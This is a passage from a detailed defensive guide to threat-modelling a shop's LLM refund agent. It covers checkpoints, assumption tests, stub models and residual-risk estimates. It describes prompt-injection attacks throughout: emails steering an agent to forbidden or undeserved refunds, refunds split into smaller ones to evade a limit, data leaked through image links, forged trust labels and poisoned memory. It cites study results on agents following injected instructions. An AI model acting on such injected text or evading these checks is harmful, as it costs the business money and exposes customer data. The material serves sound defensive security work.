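### Microsoft's guidance for AI systems

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* gives three reasons why threat models for ordinary software need adapting. The same input can produce different outputs. Developers optimise models to be helpful and compliant, and this "instruction-following bias" makes the models easier to manipulate. Tools and memory let one failure spread to other components.

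Microsoft advises teams to model how the system actually operates, which can differ from the design documents. It tells them to record how software assembles the prompt, which tools the model can call, where the system requires human approval, and how it enforces that requirement. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter version of the advice, adds tool permissions. It also says that the extra controls take development effort and staff time and reduce speed.

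Two recommendations fit the checkpoint well. One is to limit the damage a failure can do instead of trying to make the model behave perfectly. The other is to decide early what the system must never do. The shop's list could be:

- never refund more than £50 without an employee's approval
- never refund an order delivered more than 30 days ago
- never refund an order that the sender didn't place
- never show one customer another customer's record

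Each item describes an effect the shop can recognise from its own records, whatever the model outputs. "Never pay an undeserved refund" can't go on the list because the records don't show whether a kettle works.

Microsoft's guidance distinguishes less carefully between kinds of control. It lists the marking of untrusted text alongside restricted tool access and allow-lists, and says they all "assume the model may misunderstand intent". Restricted access still works when the model misunderstands, but marking works only if the model treats the marked text as untrusted. Microsoft also describes residual risk as an expected property of non-determinism, but that is only part of the explanation, because a customer who lies about a broken kettle could get £40 from a perfectly predictable model too.

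### The new diagram

The checkpoint sits between the model and the tools, and changes these flows:

| Data flow | From | To | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed tool call | Model | Checkpoint | Used to go straight to the tool; still crosses the action boundary |
| Allowed call | Checkpoint | Lookup, reply or refund tool | New |
| Refusal | Checkpoint | Model, through its prompt | New |
| Call that needs review | Checkpoint | Employee | New |
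| Policy | Policy file | Checkpoint | New |
| Facts about the sender and order | Mail server and order records | Checkpoint | New |
| Refund total for the month | Running total | Checkpoint, which also updates it | New |
| Decision | Checkpoint | Action log | New |
| Standing instructions | System prompt file | Model, through its prompt | Now leaves the trusted part of the system |

In the first version of the threat model, the system prompt reached the model without crossing a trust boundary. Now everything the model receives leaves the trusted part of the system, so the team must consider what an attacker could do with each piece. For example, the system prompt must not contain a password. Hernan and colleagues made a similar change when they replaced the software on each salesperson's laptop with a plain external entity. Microsoft similarly applies the principle "assume breach" to AI,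 advising teams to design systems that can withstand prompt injection.

The team shouldn't copy the laptop example exactly, because STRIDE allows fewer categories for an external entity than for a process. OWASP's *Threat generation*, part of the manual for the Threat Dragon tool, explains that the tool offers only the categories allowed for each type of element. If the team redrew the language model as an external entity, Threat Dragon would no longer offer tampering for it. The shop still runs the program that builds the prompt, so it should keep the language model as a process and put a trust boundary around it.

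Losing trust in the model is also not a reason to mark it "out of scope". Threat Dragon doesn't let users add threats to an out-of-scope element. The equivalent setting in Microsoft's tool stops the tool from generating threats for the element, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool feature overview* labels the setting "not recommended".

Keeping the threat model in a text format, such as IriusRisk's *Open Threat Model (OTM)*, can make it easy to review the language model's move to a less trusted zone. OTM assigns components to trust zones, so the move shows up when somebody compares the two versions of the threat model.

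### Assumptions that somebody can test

OWASP recommends that a threat model list assumptions that the team can check or challenge later. Testing the old assumption would only give the shop another attack success rate. The new assumptions are about code and settings, so a single failed test means there is a fault that a developer can find and fix.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* gives an example of such a list. Its trusted components are the code that intercepts actions, the code that tracks where data came from, and the monitor. It also assumes that the policy matches what the user wants, but it assumes nothing about the model's reasoning. Aljumaily and colleagues also trust the tools and the approval channel. The shop needs to add both to its list, since a "cancel order" tool that pays refunds would get around a correct checkpoint.

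| ID | Assumption | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Every refund, reply and lookup passes through the checkpoint | Switch off the checkpoint and confirm that all three tools stop working |
| A2 | The checkpoint has loaded the policy | Propose a refund of £50.01 each time the agent starts |
| A3 | Errors lead to refusal | Damage the policy file, then disconnect the order records, and propose a valid refund each time |
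| A4 | The agent program can't change the policy, the monthly total or an approval | Try to change each one from the agent program's account |
| A5 | Code decides when an employee must review a call | Exceed the monthly total with a call that claims to need no review |
| A6 | Facts about the sender and order come from the shop's own systems | Send a forged email and a forwarded one |
| A7 | The policy forbids everything on the "never" list | Compare the two, and try to break each item on the list |

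The short identifiers let the team refer to an assumption in a test result or bug report without repeating it. They follow W3C's draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), which recommends them for the parts of a diagram. A5 is on the list because Microsoft calls it a critical design mistake to let the model decide when a person must review an action.

A7 is the hardest to establish. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits, and *Agenra* notes that a monitor can't enforce a missing rule.

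### Why the tampering threat stays open

The old entry treated every undeserved refund alike, because the old control did too. The checkpoint stops some consequences of an injected email and lets others through, so the team needs a separate entry for each of these:

- an action that the policy forbids, such as the £600 refund
- in-policy misuse, such as the £40 refund for a working kettle
- false text in a permitted message

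The original tampering threat stays in the threat model as their common cause. The checkpoint runs only after the LLM has proposed a call. By then, the email is already in the prompt and may have changed the LLM's output. The checkpoint can only stop the altered prompt from leading to a forbidden action.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. In a simulated Slack workspace, injected text told an agent to invite an attacker's user, add the user to a channel and then remove them. In eleven cases, an agent running on a Llama model issued all three calls even though the system refused every one. The attacker never got a user into the workspace, but the injected text kept influencing the model after each refusal.

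If the team marked the tampering threat "mitigated", some readers might never see it. OWASP's *Getting started* explains that Threat Dragon's reports can leave out mitigated threats. DefectDojo, a program for tracking security problems, can import Threat Dragon's files, and its *OWASP Threat Dragon* says mitigated threats are imported as inactive. A developer who later gives the agent a memory would have no open entry warning that emails can alter what the model writes.

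The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *How to audit unmitigated threats* gives a standard way to record such a threat in Microsoft's tool. The team sets the status to "Needs Investigation" and writes that the threat is valid but not mitigated, citing the document that describes the design. The explanation suits the shop, but the status doesn't, because the team has already investigated the threat.

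The threat model is clearer if the control and the threat have separate statuses, so that the shop can record the checkpoint as implemented and the tampering as open. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* uses statuses such as "Implemented" and "In Progress" for controls, and a separate decision about the remaining risk.

### STRIDE for the checkpoint

The checkpoint now decides which refunds go out, so attackers have a reason to target it directly. Aljumaily and colleagues reasonably leave denial of service and attacks on the monitor itself out of their experiment, but the shop has to consider both. Because the checkpoint is a process, it can face threats in all six categories.

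| Category | Threat to the checkpoint | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A call claims to belong to another customer's ticket | Software attaches the ticket number, and the model can't set it |
| Tampering | Someone raises the £50 limit in the policy file | A second employee approves every policy change |
| Repudiation | The shop can't show which rules allowed a refund | The log records the policy version with each decision |
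| Information disclosure | The log builds up a copy of customers' records | The log keeps only the fields that the rules use |
| Denial of service | One malformed request stops refunds for everyone | The checkpoint handles each ticket separately |
| Elevation of privilege | A developer's old test account can call the refund tool directly | The refund tool accepts calls only from the checkpoint |

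Most of these attackers are dishonest employees or intruders rather than customers writing emails, because changing the policy file or using a test account takes access to the shop's systems. The old entry did not mention them, so the revised model has to add them.

The policy file, running total and log are data stores, and they need checking too. The running total is easy to overlook, but anyone who can reset it to zero gets another £1,000 of automatic refunds, even if the checkpoint applies every rule correctly.

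### Testing with a model that always misbehaves

The key test follows directly from the assumption that the model is compromised. It replaces the language model with a stub, a small piece of code that always proposes forbidden calls, and connects the tools to test accounts. The rest of the system stays the same.

```
for each forbidden action, written in several ways:
    reset the test accounts
    run the agent program on an ordinary email
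        with a stub that ignores its prompt
        and proposes the action until the turn limit
    FAIL if the forbidden effect occurred
```

Testing with the stub is harsher than sending hostile emails to a real model, because the stub never resists and every run reaches the checkpoint. When a real model resists an email, the test doesn't show what the checkpoint would have done. With the stub, the result doesn't depend on finding clever wording, and the shop can repeat the test after every code change without paying for a model.

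The stub should try several versions of each forbidden action, because a checkpoint may recognise only the obvious one. Aljumaily and colleagues tested their checkpoints with variants such as lists of recipients, field names with different capitalisation, and numbers written as text. For the shop, the stub could address a reply to both the sender and a stranger, or put the refund in a field called "Amount" instead of "amount". It should also try sequences, such as several small refunds or two refunds at the same moment. It should include a link to an outside image in the text it writes for employees, because some leaks don't need a tool call.

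The test has to check what the agent's calls did, not just which calls it proposed. In *NOMOS*, the benchmark counted the eleven Slack cases, 10.5% of that set, as successful attacks because it scored the calls that the agent issued, even though the gate had blocked all of them. The shop should therefore check the test payment account, the outgoing mail and the database's record of lookups. This would also catch the opposite error, where the log shows no forbidden refund but money has left through the "cancel order" tool.

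The forbidden actions should come from the "never" list, not the policy file. Suppose the shop runs the test on its first policy. The checkpoint refuses the £600 refund in every format, but the stub collects the full price of the coffee machine in twelve smaller refunds. It also gets a £40 refund on a stranger's order, because the policy restricts lookups, but not refunds, to the sender's account. A test that checked only the rules already in the policy would have missed both. The team adds the missing rules, sends any second refund on the same order to an employee, and reruns the test.

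A checkpoint that refused every call would also pass. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports a similar problem in 4,500 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Full enforcement reduced attack success from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate privileged request that came from a user or a tool. The shop therefore needs a second stub that proposes legitimate calls, such as the £40 refund for the broken kettle, and a test that fails if the checkpoint refuses them.

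A third stub can measure in-policy misuse by proposing the largest refunds the policy allows on recent orders until the checkpoint sends one to an employee. Under the revised policy, it can take £1,000 in a month, which requires at least twenty orders. The test shows the most the shop can lose through automatic refunds, rather than giving a pass or fail.

Some tests with a real model are still worthwhile, because a developer writes the stub's calls by hand and may not anticipate every form a model's arguments can take. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* includes such a test, in which hostile text asks models for file paths that lead outside the permitted folder, and the software checks the paths the models produce.

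### From test results to claims

OWASP describes threat modelling as producing an assurance argument, in which a few broad claims rest on narrower claims or on evidence. The shop's main claim, that no email can make the agent do anything on the "never" list, rests on the stub test and on assumptions A1 to A7. If one of the tests fails, the team can no longer make the claim, even if no attack has occurred.

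*Threat Modeling Tools*, a book chapter on Shostack's website, advises teams to track threats in the bug-tracking system they already use. The shop could give each assumption a ticket that links to its latest test result, and reopen the ticket if a test fails. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* counts a control as implemented only when the team can point to the files, functions and lines of code that provide it. If the shop rented its checkpoint from a vendor and could not read the code, it would have to record the control as planned unless the vendor or an outside auditor supplied evidence.

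Version 2.0 of CycloneDX, an international standard for machine-readable lists of software components, may make such evidence easier to pass on. It is due this autumn and will also cover threat models, with the evidence, date and author of each claim. It will be able to record both what an agent is allowed to do and what testers have observed it doing, so a payment provider could compare the two before giving the shop's agent access.

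### What to do with the old defence

The system prompt still contains the sentence, and the shop might also have added a detector by now. The shop has to decide whether to keep either.

Part of the case for removal is that every prompt defence adds text for the model to process, and a detector adds another model call. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding spotlighting and a detector to the task-bound checkpoint also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 98% to 93%. It cut the success of single attacks from 4% to 0.3% but made no difference against a fully compromised model.

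False confidence is a more serious danger. A manager who sees a detector in the threat model might decide that it is safe to raise the £50 limit to £200. In the same simulation, the researchers relaxed a control in a similar way, sending fewer calls to a human reviewer and relying on a second layer that tracked untrusted data. When this tracking failed completely, 7.7% of episodes included a severe action, compared with 1.7% under the stricter review setting. This test used one of the weaker checkpoints. The researchers conclude that each layer should be safe on its own, although the figures depend on their assumptions about reviewers.

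The main reason to keep the old prompt defences is that the checkpoint lets through in-policy misuse and false text. They also reduce the number of forbidden proposals, which means fewer refusals in the log and fewer requests for employees to review. Aljumaily and colleagues recommend treating prompt defences as "noise reduction", but that undervalues their use against false text.

The shop should keep the sentence in the system prompt, since that takes very little effort. It should keep a detector only if tests on the shop's own emails show that the detector stops enough attacks to justify blocking some honest customers. The claim about forbidden actions can't rely on either defence, because it has to hold even when the model obeys every hostile email. The stub test automatically excludes the effect of the sentence, because a stub doesn't read the system prompt. If the detector sits in front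 of the model, the team has to switch it off for the test.

### The entry after the revision

| ID | Threat | Category | Control | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Text in an email or customer record alters the prompt | Tampering | Sentence in the system prompt, to reduce frequency only | Attack success rate on the shop's own model and prompt | Open |
| T1.1 | The altered prompt leads to an action on the "never" list | Elevation of privilege or information disclosure | Checkpoint | Stub test, A1–A7 | Mitigated while the tests pass |
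| T1.2 | The altered prompt leads to a refund that the policy allows but the shop doesn't owe | Elevation of privilege | Monthly total, review of second refunds | At most £1,000 a month without review | Open, needs a decision |
| T1.3 | The altered prompt leads to false text in a reply or a summary for staff | Tampering | Sentence in the system prompt, approved answers on dangerous subjects | An employee reads a sample of replies | Open, needs a decision |

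The threat model now has more open entries, although the system is safer. The old entry was marked "mitigated" because of an instruction that the LLM might ignore. In the new version, only T1.1 is marked "mitigated", and it can lose that status if a test fails.

Later changes need only part of this work. *NOMOS* found that an operator could replace one model with another without rebuilding the policy, though it tested only two models. If the shop changes its model, it has to measure the attack success rate for T1 again and check that the software still reads the new model's calls correctly. It doesn't have to repeat the stub tests, since they never used the model. If it changes the checkpoint's code or policy, it has to rerun the stub tests but doesn't have to measure the model again. If it adds a tool, the team has to go back to the diagram.

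Some reasons to review the threat model come from outside the team. Microsoft revised its list of agent failures in 2026, so a team that used the 2025 list should check what has changed. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* recommends a review after every security incident and at least once a quarter.

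## Scoring and recording the residual risk

For entries T1.2 and T1.3 in the revised threat model, someone at the shop still has to decide whether the business can tolerate undeserved refunds of up to £50 and false text in messages. They need an estimate of the remaining harm to make that decision.

### Definition and acceptance

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines residual risk as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". A later definition in NIST's glossary is "risk that remains after risk responses have been documented and performed", so a control that exists only in a plan doesn't reduce it. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* applies the same idea. The team starts with the inherent risk (severity multiplied by likelihood), then accounts for how effective each control is and whether it is in place, so a threat with no working control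 keeps its full inherent risk.

US government agencies have a formal rule about who accepts residual risk. The current version, which CSF Tools' *CA-6* reproduces, requires an agency to make a senior official responsible for authorising a system before it starts operating. According to the guidance to an earlier version, in Tenable's *SECURITY AUTHORIZATION*, these officials explicitly accept the risk and either oversee the budget or answer for the operations the system supports.

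Companies are more likely to use the international standard ISO/IEC 27005. Its 2022 edition has separate clauses on identifying risk owners, on their approval of the risk treatment plan, and on acceptance of the residual risk. According to the training body PECB, acceptance was a separate stage in the previous edition and is now a decision point.

*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* adds that risk owners should be business stakeholders, not only technical staff. At the shop, the natural owner is the head of customer service, whose budget pays for refunds. The developer who built the checkpoint can supply the evidence but has no authority to accept the loss. As David C advises, the owner should also know that prompt injection will remain a residual risk whatever product the shop buys.

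Under the MAESTRO procedure, a team can accept, mitigate, transfer or defer a risk. If the team defers it, the record needs a date and interim controls. If none of these options is acceptable, the shop can remove the refund tool from the agent.

### The part of the risk that a checkpoint changes

NIST treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. Likelihood combines the chance that somebody starts an attack with the chance that the attack, once started, does any harm, however small. It always refers to a period, such as the next year. A public support address is almost certain to receive some hostile emails in a year, so the shop can estimate how many instead of whether any will arrive:

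expected loss per year = N × p × L

where N is the number of hostile emails, p is the probability that an email leads to a refund the shop doesn't owe, and L is the loss each time.

An instruction-following defence lowers p but doesn't change L. The checkpoint never reads the email, so it doesn't affect how likely the model is to follow the email's instructions. The Qwen models, for example, proposed the attacker's calls about as often with a checkpoint as without one. The checkpoint instead limits the effects a proposal can have. For a refund that the policy forbids, p falls to zero as long as assumptions A1 to A7 hold. For a refund that the policy allows, p is unchanged, but L can't exceed £50.

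N may change as well. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for attackers changing their timing, target, resources or method in response to a new control. Someone who discovers the shop's limits might wait for the first of the month, when the running total resets, or buy from several accounts. They might give up on refunds and try to plant false text in the summaries that employees read. Others will move on to a shop with no checkpoint. NIST warns that these responses are not always predictable, so the shop should recount hostile emails after installing the checkpoint.

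### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the shop receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs £500. Before the checkpoint, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × £500 = £10,000 a year. Under the compromised-model assumption, all 1,000 emails succeed, so the worst-case loss is £500,000 a year.

The checkpoint allows up to £50 per refund and £1,000 a month before review. These limits reduce the expected loss to 1,000 × 0.02 × £50 = £1,000, and the worst case to 12 × £1,000 = £12,000.

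| Estimate | Before | After | Assumptions behind the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | £10,000 | £1,000 | 1,000 hostile emails, a 2% success rate, one £50 refund per success, a working checkpoint |
| Worst case per year | £500,000 | £12,000 | A working checkpoint, and employees who refuse every undeserved refund they review |

The record needs both estimates because a better model could produce the same expected loss as the checkpoint. If the shop kept the old design and switched to a model that obeyed only 0.2% of hostile emails, the expected loss would also be £1,000. But the worst case would still be £500,000, and a newly published attack could raise the success rate again.

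With the checkpoint, the loss in a year is

Σ min(£1,000, £50 × sₘ)

where sₘ is the number of successful emails in month *m* and the sum runs over twelve months. If the successes are spread evenly over the year, the two designs compare as follows.

| Success rate | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | £1,000 | £100 |
| 2% | £10,000 | £1,000 |
| 20% | £100,000 | £10,000 |
| 100% | £500,000 | £12,000 |

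The loss stops rising once the success rate reaches 24%, so the team could be badly wrong about the model and still have a usable worst-case estimate.

The expected loss of £1,000 assumes that all attackers know the policy and request £50 on a recent order of their own. This is probably a little pessimistic, since an attacker who still asks for £500 gets nothing. However, one successful email could produce refunds on several orders, which would raise the expected loss but not the worst case.

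The old worst case is less reliable than the new one. The starting design didn't limit refunds to £500, so that figure is only a guess about what attackers would ask for, and a refund on a £3,000 order would exceed it. The £50 limit is a rule in code that the shop can test.

The £12,000 estimate also depends on the reviewer. If an employee approved everything sent for review, 1,000 emails with one £50 refund each would cost £50,000. The estimate depends even more on the checkpoint. If the policy failed to load and nobody noticed for a month, about 83 hostile emails would reach an agent with no limits and, at £500 each, could cost about £42,000. The test that runs each time the agent starts is therefore part of the evidence for the estimate, because it shortens the time such a fault can last.

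### Tests with no successes

The 2% success rate would normally come from a test. A team that enters zero because no attack succeeded may understate the risk. In the experiment by Aljumaily and colleagues, for example, none of the 156 attacks got past spotlighting with a detector on the larger model.

If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

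*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of 156 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 1.9%. If the true rate were 1.9%, about one in twenty such tests would show no successes by luck. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 156 | 1.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
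| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A team that entered 0% after 156 attempts would record an expected loss of £0. If it entered 1.9% instead, the expected loss could be as high as £9,500 a year before the checkpoint and £950 a year after it.

Even 1.9% may be too low, because the 156 episodes covered only 13 tasks and may not be independent. If episodes on the same task tend to turn out the same way, they provide less information than 156 independent attempts would. If they always do, the test amounts to 13 attempts, and the highest compatible rate is 21%.

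The calculation also applies only to attacks like those in the test, which were static. The record should therefore include who wrote the attacks and whether the writers could revise them after a failed attempt.

The checkpoint is deterministic, so a stub that proposes a £600 refund 156 times provides no more evidence than one that proposes it once. The stub test becomes stronger when the stub tries a wider range of calls, formats and sequences. The shop should record what the stub tried and the results instead of a percentage, which would wrongly suggest that the calls were a random sample.

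### AegisAgent's ratings

Many teams rate risks in words instead of money, as Kumar (2026) does in *AegisAgent — Threat Model*. The June 2026 version rates the impact and likelihood of 24 threats as if nobody had addressed them, then adds a residual rating that accounts for the listed controls. Six of the threats concern the origin of content.

| Threat | Impact before | Likelihood before | Main control | Residual risk |
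|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text leads to a privileged action | Critical | High | A fixed rule against state-changing actions that untrusted outside content triggers | Low |
| An outsider's text moves private data to a public place | Critical | Medium | A default ban on such transfers, and an alert for the sequence of calls | Low |
| Harmless-looking text gets past a classifier | High | Medium | Classifiers can tighten restrictions but never loosen them | Medium |
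| An attacker forges a trust label | Critical | Low | The server sets labels from authenticated sources | Low |
| An attacker alters a tool's description | High | Medium | A comparison with a stored fingerprint of the description | Low |
| Poisoned memory drives later actions | High | Medium | Approval and origin checks on what enters memory, not yet built | High |

The rating for poisoned memory follows the MAESTRO rule that planned controls do not lower a risk rating. Some ratings outside this table are similarly cautious. For instance, Kumar leaves the risk of an unauthorised approver at Medium because it depends on how each customer sets up its user accounts.

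The "Low" rating for injection depends on correct labels, because the rule blocks an action only if the content that triggered it is labelled "untrusted". Kumar concedes that the rule doesn't catch a source that a classifier has wrongly labelled as trusted, and rates that threat Medium two rows further down. The forwarded email at the support desk would be a similar case. Someone who read only the injection row would underestimate the risk. The shop can prevent this by listing correct labels (A6) as an assumption in the same record as the rating.

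A single word for the residual risk also doesn't show whether the likelihood or the impact has fallen. AegisAgent's rule makes a harmful action less likely, but if a wrong label lets one through, the damage can be as bad as before. The shop's limit on refunds keeps losses small but leaves them about as likely. Rating likelihood and impact again separately after the control is added would show which has fallen.

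The rating also doesn't show what the control prevents the agent from doing. If the shop adopted AegisAgent's rule, the software would refuse every refund or send it for approval, including the £40 for the broken kettle, because every refund starts with a customer's email. That would reduce the risk further than the £50 limit does, but the agent would no longer issue refunds on its own.

These are one project's ratings of its own product. Kumar lists the tests that should support them but reports no results, and the tables have no columns for risk owners or review dates. Kumar does give reasons for accepting some risks, which many threat models leave out. For example, the product's attack monitoring uses fixed rules that may miss new kinds of attack, and Kumar accepts this because attackers could manipulate a machine-learning system.

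### Scores from an attack-defence tree

An attack-defence tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top, the steps towards it below, and defences attached to the steps they obstruct. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) presents such trees for a healthcare assistant that answers patients' and clinicians' questions and retrieves health records. In one path, prompt injection leads to altered medical guidance. The attacker must first reach the prompt, for example through a hijacked computer, and then deliver an injection that succeeds.

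They scored the difficulty of each step with a formula from the CVSS severity scale:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors are the access an attacker needs, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires, and whether a legitimate user has to do something. A higher score means an easier attack. Where the attacker can choose between several methods, the tree uses the highest score, because the attacker will choose the easiest. Where the attacker has to complete two steps in order, it uses the lower score, because the attacker can't avoid the harder step. The impact of reaching the goal adds 3.60, and the total is rounded up to one decimal place.

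| Controls | Reaching the prompt | Delivering the injection | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Protection against hijacked computers only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 6.5 |
| Protection for every way of reaching the prompt | 1.62 | 2.22 | 5.3 |
| Prompt guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protection for every way in, and human approval of serious actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

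Human approval doesn't lower the score in the last row because reaching the prompt is already just as hard. Nagaraja and Bahsi find this useful for seeing where more spending wouldn't reduce the score further, though they still value human approval as a last resort. At the support desk, anyone can reach the prompt by sending an email, so the tree would point straight to the later steps.

The method is a poor fit for a limit on refunds. Nagaraja and Bahsi mention controls that limit damage, but their calculation keeps the impact fixed, so a control can lower the score only by making the attack harder. For example, in a related attack path, where the attacker manipulates the software that coordinates tasks, task allow-lists, signed plans and integrity checks together lower the score from 7.5 to 5.3. The shop's £50 limit does not make any email harder to write, so the score would stay at 7.5.

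The shop could change the method and lower the integrity impact from "high" to "low", which would also lower the score on the CVSS scale from 7.5 to 5.3. But the scale has so few levels that a limit of £5 and a limit of £50 could easily get the same score. It can't represent a fall in the worst case from £500,000 to £12,000.

The scores are also judgments rather than measurements. Nagaraja and Bahsi took them from published software flaws that resemble each step, and assumed that guardrails such as delimiters raise the complexity of an injection from low to high. That assumption seems to overrate delimiters, which Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks often beat. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that many of their starting scores cluster around 7.5 and that equal scores do not mean equal risks. They recommend the scores mainly for ranking and comparing paths. The shop could use them to decide which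 entry to work on next, but the head of customer service needs the figures in pounds to decide whether to accept a loss.

### The completed record

*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* calls for a business reason, a named owner, a review schedule and the events that would reopen the decision. It schedules reviews monthly for critical residual risks, quarterly for high ones, every six months for medium ones and yearly for low ones. A fixed date makes sense because, as NIST notes, systems and threats change, so any risk assessment is valid only for a limited time.

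The owner can also ask for a different limit before accepting the residual risk. Halving the monthly total to £500 would halve the worst case to £6,000, but employees would have to review more honest refunds. The owner can use these estimates to decide whether the reduction is worth the extra work.

The record below covers T1.2, refunds that the policy allows but the shop doesn't owe. The shop is invented, as are the record's names, dates and test results. T1.3, false text in messages, needs a separate record because a limit in pounds can't cap the harm to a customer who follows dangerous advice.

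| Field | Residual-risk record for T1.2 |
|---|---|
| Remaining threat | Text in an email or customer record leads the agent to request a refund that the policy allows but the shop doesn't owe |
| Inherent risk | Expected loss £10,000 a year; worst case £500,000 a year |
| Controls counted | £50 limit per refund; £1,000 a month before review; review of any second refund on an order; refunds only on the sender's own orders from the last 30 days |
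| Assumptions | A1 to A7 hold; about 1,000 hostile emails a year; one refund per success; employees refuse undeserved refunds that they review |
| Evidence for the expected loss | 6 of 300 test emails succeeded, or 2% (95% interval about 0.7% to 4.3%); attackers did not revise the emails after failures |
| Evidence for the worst case | All stub tests passed on 5 October 2026, with the list of calls, formats and sequences attached |
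| Expected loss | £1,000 a year (about £350 to £2,150 over the interval) |
| Worst case | £12,000 a year while the assumptions hold |
| Residual level | Medium |
| Decision and reason | Accepted, because reviewing every refund would cost more in staff time than the worst case |
| Owner | R. Patel, head of customer service |
| Accepted on | 7 October 2026 |
| Next review | 7 April 2027 |
| Reopen if the shop adds a tool | Check whether the tool can move money, then repeat the stub tests |
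| Reopen if the policy changes | Recalculate both estimates and repeat the stub tests |
| Reopen if the model changes | Measure the success rate again and recalculate the expected loss |
| Reopen if anyone reports a bypass | Withdraw the worst-case figure and suspend automatic refunds until the shop has fixed and retested the checkpoint |
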